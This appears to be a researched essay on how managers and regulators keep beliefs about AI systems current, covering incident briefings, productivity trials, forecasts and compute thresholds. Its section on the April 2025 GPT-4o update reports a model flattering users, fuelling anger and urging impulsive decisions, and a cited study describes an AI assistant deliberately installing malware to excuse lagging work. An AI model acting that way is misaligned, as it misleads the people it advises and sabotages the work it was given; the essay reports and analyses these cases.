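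The students filled in a questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it. Of the 36 who took part, 30 answered both. Two-thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody said it had made them less so. Both questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent to address in high-stakes uses of AI:

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
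| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the 30 students changed their answer, but the overall shift could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 on one test and 0.34 on another). The study had no control group, so talking to classmates might have had the same effect. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and some students may have wanted to please them.

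Feffer and colleagues suspect that students shifted their priorities towards safety because the database contains so many reports of problems such as self-driving car accidents. If so, those priorities depended on which incidents journalists cover and volunteers submit. The students narrowed the selection further by choosing striking cases, and 16 of the 31 they picked were about safety. One student wrote, "I did not realize there were so many incidents." But nobody can tell whether a few hundred incidents is a lot without knowing how often people used the systems involved.

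Students weren't asked to predict how often a particular system would fail, so the study can't show whether their beliefs became better calibrated. They did learn that little often happens after a failure, which they wouldn't have found in test scores. When they recorded how each incident had ended, many wrote "unclear" or "no".

### Blaming every algorithm for one failure

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines whether a failure also lowers people's expectations of other algorithms. Its 13 experiments, mostly about government services, involved 3,724 people.

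In one experiment, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to make a mistake doing the same job in Kentucky. The table shows the results of this experiment and five others. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

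| Service and participants | Number of people | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, people in computing and high-tech fields | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online workers | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
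| Family benefits, parents | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints, online workers | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

People with technical backgrounds generalised about as much as everyone else. People seem to generalise mainly because they think algorithms are alike. In the unemployment experiment, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, and people doing it 4.46. In another experiment, participants who also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, expected the next algorithm to fail about as often as the next person.

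The difference also disappeared when participants read that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. This result is less reassuring, because participants had no evidence that the person would catch the algorithm's mistakes. A briefing that ends with "a member of staff now reviews every decision" could make readers more confident than they should be.

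Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but their experiments compare beliefs about algorithms with beliefs about people, not with actual failure rates. Some generalising is sensible, because two states that buy the same software get the same faults. Participants usually had no way of knowing whether the software was the same. A briefing should therefore list the other products that share the faulty part, and any similar products that don't.

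Generalising too widely could do harm. People said they would be less likely to apply for benefits they needed after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations for disability benefits and 0.55 for family benefits. These are stated intentions, and nobody in the experiments gave up any money.

People also generalise from one AI's immoral behaviour. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told participants about an assistant, either an AI or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. The story lowered participants' moral opinion of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when the assistant was human. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether people would rely less on a different AI system.

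### Whether people become careful about the right tasks

Ideally, people who read a briefing would rely less on the system for the affected task and as much as before for everything else. No published experiment seems to have briefed people on a failure and then measured both kinds of reliance, though a few recent ones come close.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order, and saw the correct answer after every item.

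For every 10 points higher that people estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one job, they estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. So if a bad run on grammar lowers someone's estimate by 50 points, they may start on the pictures with an estimate about 15 points too low. People with lower estimates were also less likely to let the assistant answer. On the researchers' figures, a 15-point drop would cut the odds of their doing so by roughly a fifth. The estimate would also be slow to recover, because after each item participants revised their estimates only about half as much as they should have, given their own starting beliefs.

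Biswas and colleagues count it as a mistake whenever people judge an assistant at one job by its performance at another, which is too strict. If you know nothing else about an assistant, its poor grammar is weak evidence that it is also poor at other things. That evidence misled people in their study because the researchers had scripted the assistant to be bad at one job and good at another. According to their summary, *One Bad Apple* (2024) found that people who had used a poorly performing algorithm also became less willing to use unrelated ones.

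In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. To measure reliance, the researchers then had participants bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

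| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of using the tool if it kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. It is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted that they could write good ones. Even so, four extra errors lowered the average bid by only 6 cents, although they made the tool worth 20 cents less. Participants had seen a summary of the error rate before they bid, so adding a failure rate to a briefing may change behaviour less than hoped.

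The researchers had also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. But errors on simple diagrams did more to lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. This partly fits the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), which reports that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy. A briefing about a silly mistake is memorable, but it may change people's opinions of the system more than their use of it.

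Other studies recorded only what people said. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and showed them an example. About 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some of them had never heard of hallucinations, so they probably lost trust during the survey itself. More people said they were generally confident but stayed alert to errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read cards much like short briefings, each with the name of a failure, a definition and a scenario. They then described how they had responded or would respond. Their answers could suggest good advice for a briefing, but they can't show whether people would follow it.

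The insurance office could run the missing experiment itself. It could brief half its clerks, chosen at random, on the summary that left out the basement exclusion, then give every clerk ten summaries of policies with footnotes and ten of short letters. If the briefing works, the briefed clerks will check more of the policy summaries than the others do, but no more of the letter summaries.

### Failures that did no harm

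Suppose a clerk happens to know that the customer has a basement and corrects the letter before it goes out. The office might record this as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) call this a near miss, an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they judge them by the outcome, and so feel safer even though the calculated risk hasn't changed.

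Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. But Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that a near miss can make people more or less likely to prepare, depending on what kind it was. One study of evacuations in 1996 found no sign that people took Hurricane Fran less seriously because Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina.

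This research is mostly about natural disasters and other physical dangers, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But the assistant made the same mistake whether or not the clerk caught it. If only one clerk in five would have known about the basement, four out of five omissions like this one will reach the customer. A briefing on a near miss should therefore explain whether a routine check or luck prevented the harm.

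### Briefings that arrive too late

A briefing can create a stale belief if the provider has already fixed the fault. Staff who read today that the insurance office's assistant ignores everything after page 50 would go back to splitting long files by hand, even though the new version reads them in full.

Delays make this more likely. About two weeks after their class, Feffer and colleagues looked at the submissions still waiting for review at the AI Incident Database. Most full reports had waited one to two weeks, but many news links submitted without a report had waited one to two years. (The typical delay was probably shorter, since the submissions still waiting may have been unusually hard to review.) Some of the linked stories may have been about versions that were no longer available. Legal duties to report incidents may reveal some failures sooner.

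Before sending a briefing, someone should rerun the failed case several times on the current version. If the fault appears in one run out of five, three runs will all look fine about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The briefing should give the date of this check, so that someone who reads it a year later knows to repeat it. Even if the fault has gone, the case is worth adding to the office's saved tests, because a later update could bring it back.

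### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o more flattering contains most of what a briefing needs. The model had already received several major updates under the same name. This one combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

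OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the good results. User ratings were a poor safeguard in this case because people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it. Its account doesn't give a date for the first complaints, but it watched user feedback and other signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for flattery before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to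 announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

Neither this account nor the company's shorter notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, includes an estimate of how often the fault occurred. The notice mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many of them received a harmful answer. For managers who approve updates to an AI assistant, a briefing might read:

> An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24–25 April 2025 made ChatGPT far too agreeable. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem arose in ordinary conversations, and ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made it worse. We don't know how often it happened. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April 2025 and, as of 5 December 2026, has withdrawn it and announced GPT-4o's retirement. This incident isn't evidence about the model you use now. Before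 approving an update to any assistant that gives advice, you can test it by describing the same 60 bad plans to the old and new versions. If the new one challenges clearly fewer of them, that is reason enough not to approve it, even if users prefer it.

The briefing leaves out how OpenAI trained the model, because these managers can't change that. It sets the number of plans at 60 because that is about enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of bad plans that the assistant challenges.

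A briefing written on 2 May 2025, when OpenAI published its longer account, would have needed a different status and different advice. OpenAI had just moved ChatGPT users back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the most urgent step for them was to reconsider anything they had decided with ChatGPT's encouragement since 24 April. Anyone who still has a briefing from that date should replace it.

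## Keeping managers' beliefs current

The managers who approve an update may never have used the assistant. Suppose a clerk told the manager of the insurance office a year ago that the assistant ignored everything after page 50. The manager hired a temporary worker to split long files, budgeted for the wages and wrote the splitting into the office's procedures. The new version reads whole files, and a clerk could find this out in an afternoon by uploading one. But the procedures forbid that, so nobody does it, and the manager keeps paying for unnecessary work.

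The manager got this belief second-hand, and the budget would still reflect it even if the manager forgot it. The belief is also rarely tested, because a manager who decides against using AI for a job never sees how the AI would have done. A clerk who is wrong about the assistant, by contrast, will probably see a summary that contradicts the belief.

### What failing firms can and can't teach

Management researchers have long studied firms that kept acting on outdated beliefs. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how the instant-camera maker Polaroid responded to digital photography. Its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the company didn't launch one until 1996. Polaroid had always made its money on film, and senior managers expected any good product to make money that way too. They let the engineers develop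 the new technology but were slow to build the skills needed to manufacture and sell it.

Barr, Stimpert and Huff (1992), in *Cognitive Change, Strategic Action and Organization Renewal*, compared two similar American railroads, one that renewed itself and one that declined, using 25 years of their letters to shareholders. They concluded that renewal depended more on connecting changes in conditions to the company's strategy, and revising that connection over time, than on noticing the changes. They had expected the successful railroad to be better at noticing them.

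An insurance manager could repeat the railroad's mistake by reading about every new AI model but never asking whether the office still needs someone to split files. Both studies suggest that managers need to revisit their decisions as well as update their beliefs.

The case studies can't show how common outdated beliefs are among managers, because the researchers chose firms whose fate they already knew, and few people write case studies of companies that sensibly ignored a technology that came to nothing. Accounts of famous cases can also become less accurate as people retell them. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) revisits the "canonical example" of a firm that supposedly failed because it underestimated technological change. Letters to shareholders are also an imperfect record of what managers believe, because managers write them partly to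 reassure investors.

The comparison with AI is also loose. Digital cameras replaced Polaroid's product over more than a decade. An AI assistant changes part of the insurance office's work, so the office can reverse a bad decision more cheaply than Polaroid could, but it may have only months to notice the mistake.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

An experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggests that managers would not do better by simply asking the people who use the tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined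 whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
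| Measured effect | +19% |

The programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, and weeks of using it moved their average estimate by only four points.

The programmers learned so little from experience partly because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. They averaged about 15 tasks each, eight or nine with AI and about seven without. The tasks took from minutes to hours, so a difference of 19% would be hard to spot in so few. Some programmers also reported that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

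The experts did even worse, although Becker and colleagues gave them a detailed description of the study and offered to pay for accuracy. Like most managers, they had never watched these programmers work.

When a manager asks staff whether a tool saves time, they may therefore honestly say yes even though it slows them down. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without the tool would give a better answer, but it takes many tasks. Even with 246, the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

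### How the same result went out of date

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, involving 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone, AI might have made no difference to either group.

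METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The work that programmers held back could change the estimate considerably. Suppose it was 30% of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and that AI would have halved the time for that part. If AI saved 4% on the rest, the overall saving would be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. These figures are invented, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any gain. Programmers working with several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each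 task had taken.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admitted to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

People cited it for much longer than that. On 24 July 2026, Sina's Chinese news item *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) repeated it. The headline means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%" and gives neither the date of the trial nor the tools used. The 19% figure is also wrong, because someone whose tasks take 19% longer completes 16% fewer per hour.

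Others made the opposite mistake. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes posts that claimed METR's new research had found an 18% productivity boost but left out METR's warning that the data were unreliable.

A manager could record the 2025 result like this: "AI slowed 16 experienced programmers by 19% on projects they knew well, February to June 2025, mostly with Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet." A reader in late 2026 can see that it describes other people and older tools.

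### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gives a better idea of how fast such a record can age. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, 230 of them kept private for testing. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

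| When | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Before the July 2026 update | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The two middle figures come from The Decoder, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, says the rise to 16.1% happened in July. The last figure is Claude Fable 5.2's score at high effort, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 230 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means about 95 successes instead of about 6.

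Managers who relied on the trade press could easily have missed this. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, an article for human-resources managers, reported that the best agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and that by mid-2026 the figure had "barely moved". The highest score before July was below 5%, but it was already two-thirds higher than the first score. When scores are this low, managers should pay more attention to proportional growth than to percentage points gained.

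A success rate of 41.3% on the index doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of a company's work, because the index leaves out some kinds of projects, such as those that involve talking to a client, and gives every project a complete brief. The success rate also depends on the model. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so a manager whose staff used either should have expected about half as many successes as with Fable 5.2.

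Beliefs about cost also go out of date. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new models cost 20% less per token than the versions they replaced. A project that was too expensive in October might have been affordable in November, even if the manager was already right about the models' quality.

### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that most of what they said would happen within six months took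 six to 18 months.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

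The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd blames part of the error on people misreading scores. On a steady growth curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial. People who dismiss the early rise in the Remote Labor Index make the same mistake.

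Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research group, checked survey forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was nearly exact for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and about 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026. Four had failed, including claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the Ledger deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", so it is bound to contain many bold ones.

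These results are easier to reconcile given what people were predicting. Most of the forecasts that were too low were about test scores, while several of the failures in the Ledger were about jobs. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. A manager can therefore underestimate what an AI system can do while overestimating what it will do for the company.

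### More code, but less extra software than expected

The best evidence of over-optimism comes from firms that write software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. Coding assistants and AI agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or employment.

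With AI agents, the delay was in code review, where a colleague checks each change before it goes in. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to finish a feature, review takes 20%, and meetings and planning take the rest. If AI halves the writing time, the feature should take 20% less time. But if reviews also take 50% longer, the saving falls to 10%. A manager who has seen only the programmers' own figures might expect a saving of 50%.

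A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* found a similar gap. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

Staff surveys are a poor guide here because they disagree even about the direction of the trend. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. For a manager with 50 developers, the first figure implies a saving of at least 340 hours a week and the second at least 130. A manager who had already cut the team to match the first figure would have left the remaining staff short of time.

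In another survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times as much value for March 2025 and twice as much for March 2026. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so both could be accurate. Alternatively, Atlassian's developers may have forgotten how long their work used to take, or METR's respondents may have exaggerated. METR was able to examine the public output of two people who claimed at least tenfold gains, and was confident that both had overstated them.

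METR's survey also shows why the question needs careful wording. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but on the survey's three measures of value the median gain was only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI to quickly build things of little value that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an elaborate chart for a minor report.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers. That is plausible for managers who see the finished work, and engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey reported spending more time correcting AI output than developers did. But the experts in METR's trial were less accurate than the programmers. It would be safer to compare both sets of answers with the company's records of what it finished and when.

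### A register of beliefs

A manager can keep track of these beliefs in a register, a short list of the beliefs about AI that important decisions depend on. Here is an entry for the insurance office, with invented details:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant keeps exceptions from footnotes in about 60% of policy summaries. |
| Evidence | It kept them in 30 of 50 test policies. Version 2, tested on 1 December 2026. |
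| Decision resting on it | A temporary clerk checks every policy summary against the original, at $3,600 a month. |
| Review date | 1 February 2027, or within a week of a new version. |
| Result that would overturn it | The current version keeps the exception in at least 96 of 100 test policies. |

The claim is narrow enough to test, whereas nobody could tell when a claim as broad as "the assistant is unreliable" had stopped being true. The version and date show when the evidence is about an older product. Naming the decision is meant to prevent the railroad's mistake, because whoever updates the claim must then say whether the office still needs the clerk.

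The manager should decide what result would change their mind before seeing any new ones, since someone who has hired a clerk may otherwise find reasons to dismiss good results. Given the consequences of errors, the office had decided that staff could pass on a summary unread only if it had at least a 90% chance of being right. The threshold is 96 successes in 100 because the lower end of the 95% interval is then just above 90%, whereas with 95 successes it is about 89%.

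### Setting the review date

Reviewing too often wastes money on tests, and reviewing too seldom means acting on a false belief for longer. Let c be the cost of a review, k the monthly cost of acting on the belief after it has become false, r the chance in any month that it becomes false, and T the number of months between reviews. The reviews cost c/T a month. The belief becomes false between two reviews with a probability of about rT, and on average this happens halfway through, so the office acts on it for another T/2 months. That costs about k × rT × T/2 per interval, or krT/2 a month. The total monthly cost is therefore:

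cost = c/T + krT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c / kr). (The formula is an approximation that works best when rT is well below 1.)

Past updates give a rough value for r. The model behind "deepseek-chat" changed ten times in nineteen months, or about once every two months. If the insurance office's assistant changes as often, and one update in three makes a difference to footnotes, the belief becomes false about once every six months, so r is 1/6. Suppose it costs $1,200 to run and mark 100 test policies, and that an unnecessary clerk costs $3,600 a month. Then:

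T = √(2 × 1,200 / (3,600 × 1/6)) = √4 = 2 months

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the costs do. If the belief went out of date four times as often, the office should review it every month. If a false belief cost 16 times as much, perhaps because staff were passing on summaries without reading them, the office should review it every two weeks.

The review should also come before the decision gets harder to change. If the clerk's contract renews on 1 March and the office has to give a month's notice, a review in mid-February is too late, even if the formula recommends that date.

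When a manager's belief rests on a published score that is rising towards the level at which they would act, they can estimate when it will reach that level. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months. Suppose a manager had decided in July to try AI agents on freelance work once the agents succeeded 40% of the time. The best score was then 16.1%, so reaching 40% would take 1.3 doublings, or about four months, which points to early November. Anthropic published a score of 41.3% on 9 November.

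That is only one example, chosen with hindsight, and a score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%. Looking again in September, at the halfway point, would have been wise in case progress had sped up. Published tests can also stop being informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A register that relies on the company's own cases is less exposed to this problem.

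### Whether a register would work

Nobody seems to have tested whether a register like this keeps managers' beliefs accurate or improves their decisions. The AI Forecast Ledger also records dated predictions and checks them against evidence, but it covers public figures and doesn't link their predictions to decisions. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025. That is encouraging, but it is one person's assessment of their own forecasts.

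A register could also fail if managers fill it in once and then ignore the review dates, or if they say they would change a belief only if a test produced some impossibly extreme result. Someone who championed an AI purchase has a reason to protect a favorable belief about the system in the same way, so a colleague with no stake in the decision should run the review.

A large company could test the idea by asking half its team leaders, chosen at random, to keep a register for six months. It could then ask the leaders in both groups to estimate the probability that the current systems would succeed on each of a set of test cases, and score their estimates against the results. It should also count how many of each group's decisions still depended on evidence from versions no longer in use. If the leaders with registers made better predictions but had just as many outdated decisions, they would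 have noticed that the systems had changed without acting on it, like the managers of the railroad that declined.

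## Keeping regulators' beliefs current

Managers can correct their own registers, but a regulator's outdated belief may be written into law. Regulators therefore have to keep both their staff's beliefs about AI systems and the assumptions in their rules up to date.

### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Several governments use training compute, the number of operations a computer performs to train a model, to decide which AI models need special attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the reasoning. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors in predicting text. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they fail or if people misuse them. All three links are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

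| Measure | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model and share safety test results | Revoked |
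| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents; one with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force |

In December 2023, EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. The Commission said at the time that this covered the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that models above the threshold were not yet understood well enough. Two months earlier, President Biden's executive order had set a threshold ten times higher, above any publicly known model, to cover the next generation. Both thresholds were therefore based on the models of late 2023.

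California adopted the higher figure, 10²⁶, in SB 53 in 2025. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, writing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 replaced that bill but kept its figure.

### How the number aged

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes training after the main run. One reply there points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

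Like EU law, SB 53 counts later training, so the two compute thresholds can be compared directly. EU law presumes that a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the same model is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is.

Even people who follow AI policy closely can be wrong about these numbers. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that this was about 100 times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷. For a Claude model just under 10²⁶, the gap is less than tenfold. Sacks may be right about other companies' largest models, but Kaplan reports that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

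A fixed threshold ages because developers learn to get more from the same compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned of this and put the doubling time for efficiency at 16 months. That rate is itself old, since it comes from research on image classifiers built between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. Over the 38 months from the executive order to December 2026, the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model of 2023 would fall to:

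10²⁶ / 2^(38/16) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate

10²⁶ / 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the faster rate

At the faster rate, such a model would no longer cross even the EU's line.

Compute thresholds catch more models each year, because compute gets cheaper and companies buy more of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains SB 53's yearly review as a guard against this kind of "scope creep". A threshold can cover dozens of unremarkable models that used a lot of compute and still miss a strong one that used little.

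### Whether an outdated threshold is still useful

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute is cheap to calculate, companies can estimate it before training starts, and for a given method a developer can't reduce it without making the model worse. They would then use more expensive tests to determine what precautions a model needs. EU law similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users.

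This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the closer look can clear them. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan's disclosure, because a model that falls below the threshold may never get the closer look that would reveal the mistake.

One assumption in the defence is also out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning, a form of later training, using about as much compute as the main run. The EU's approach suits this change better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while the US order didn't specify whether to count them.

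Neither of those measures counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. Using loss instead of compute would solve only part of the problem. Kaplan discusses loss as a measure companies could use to pace their own progress. It would reflect a more efficient training method, but it describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it would miss whatever that stage adds.

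Regulators can instead keep revising the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updates. The paper also reports a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. On Kaplan's figures, that would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026 unless the Commission designated them individually.

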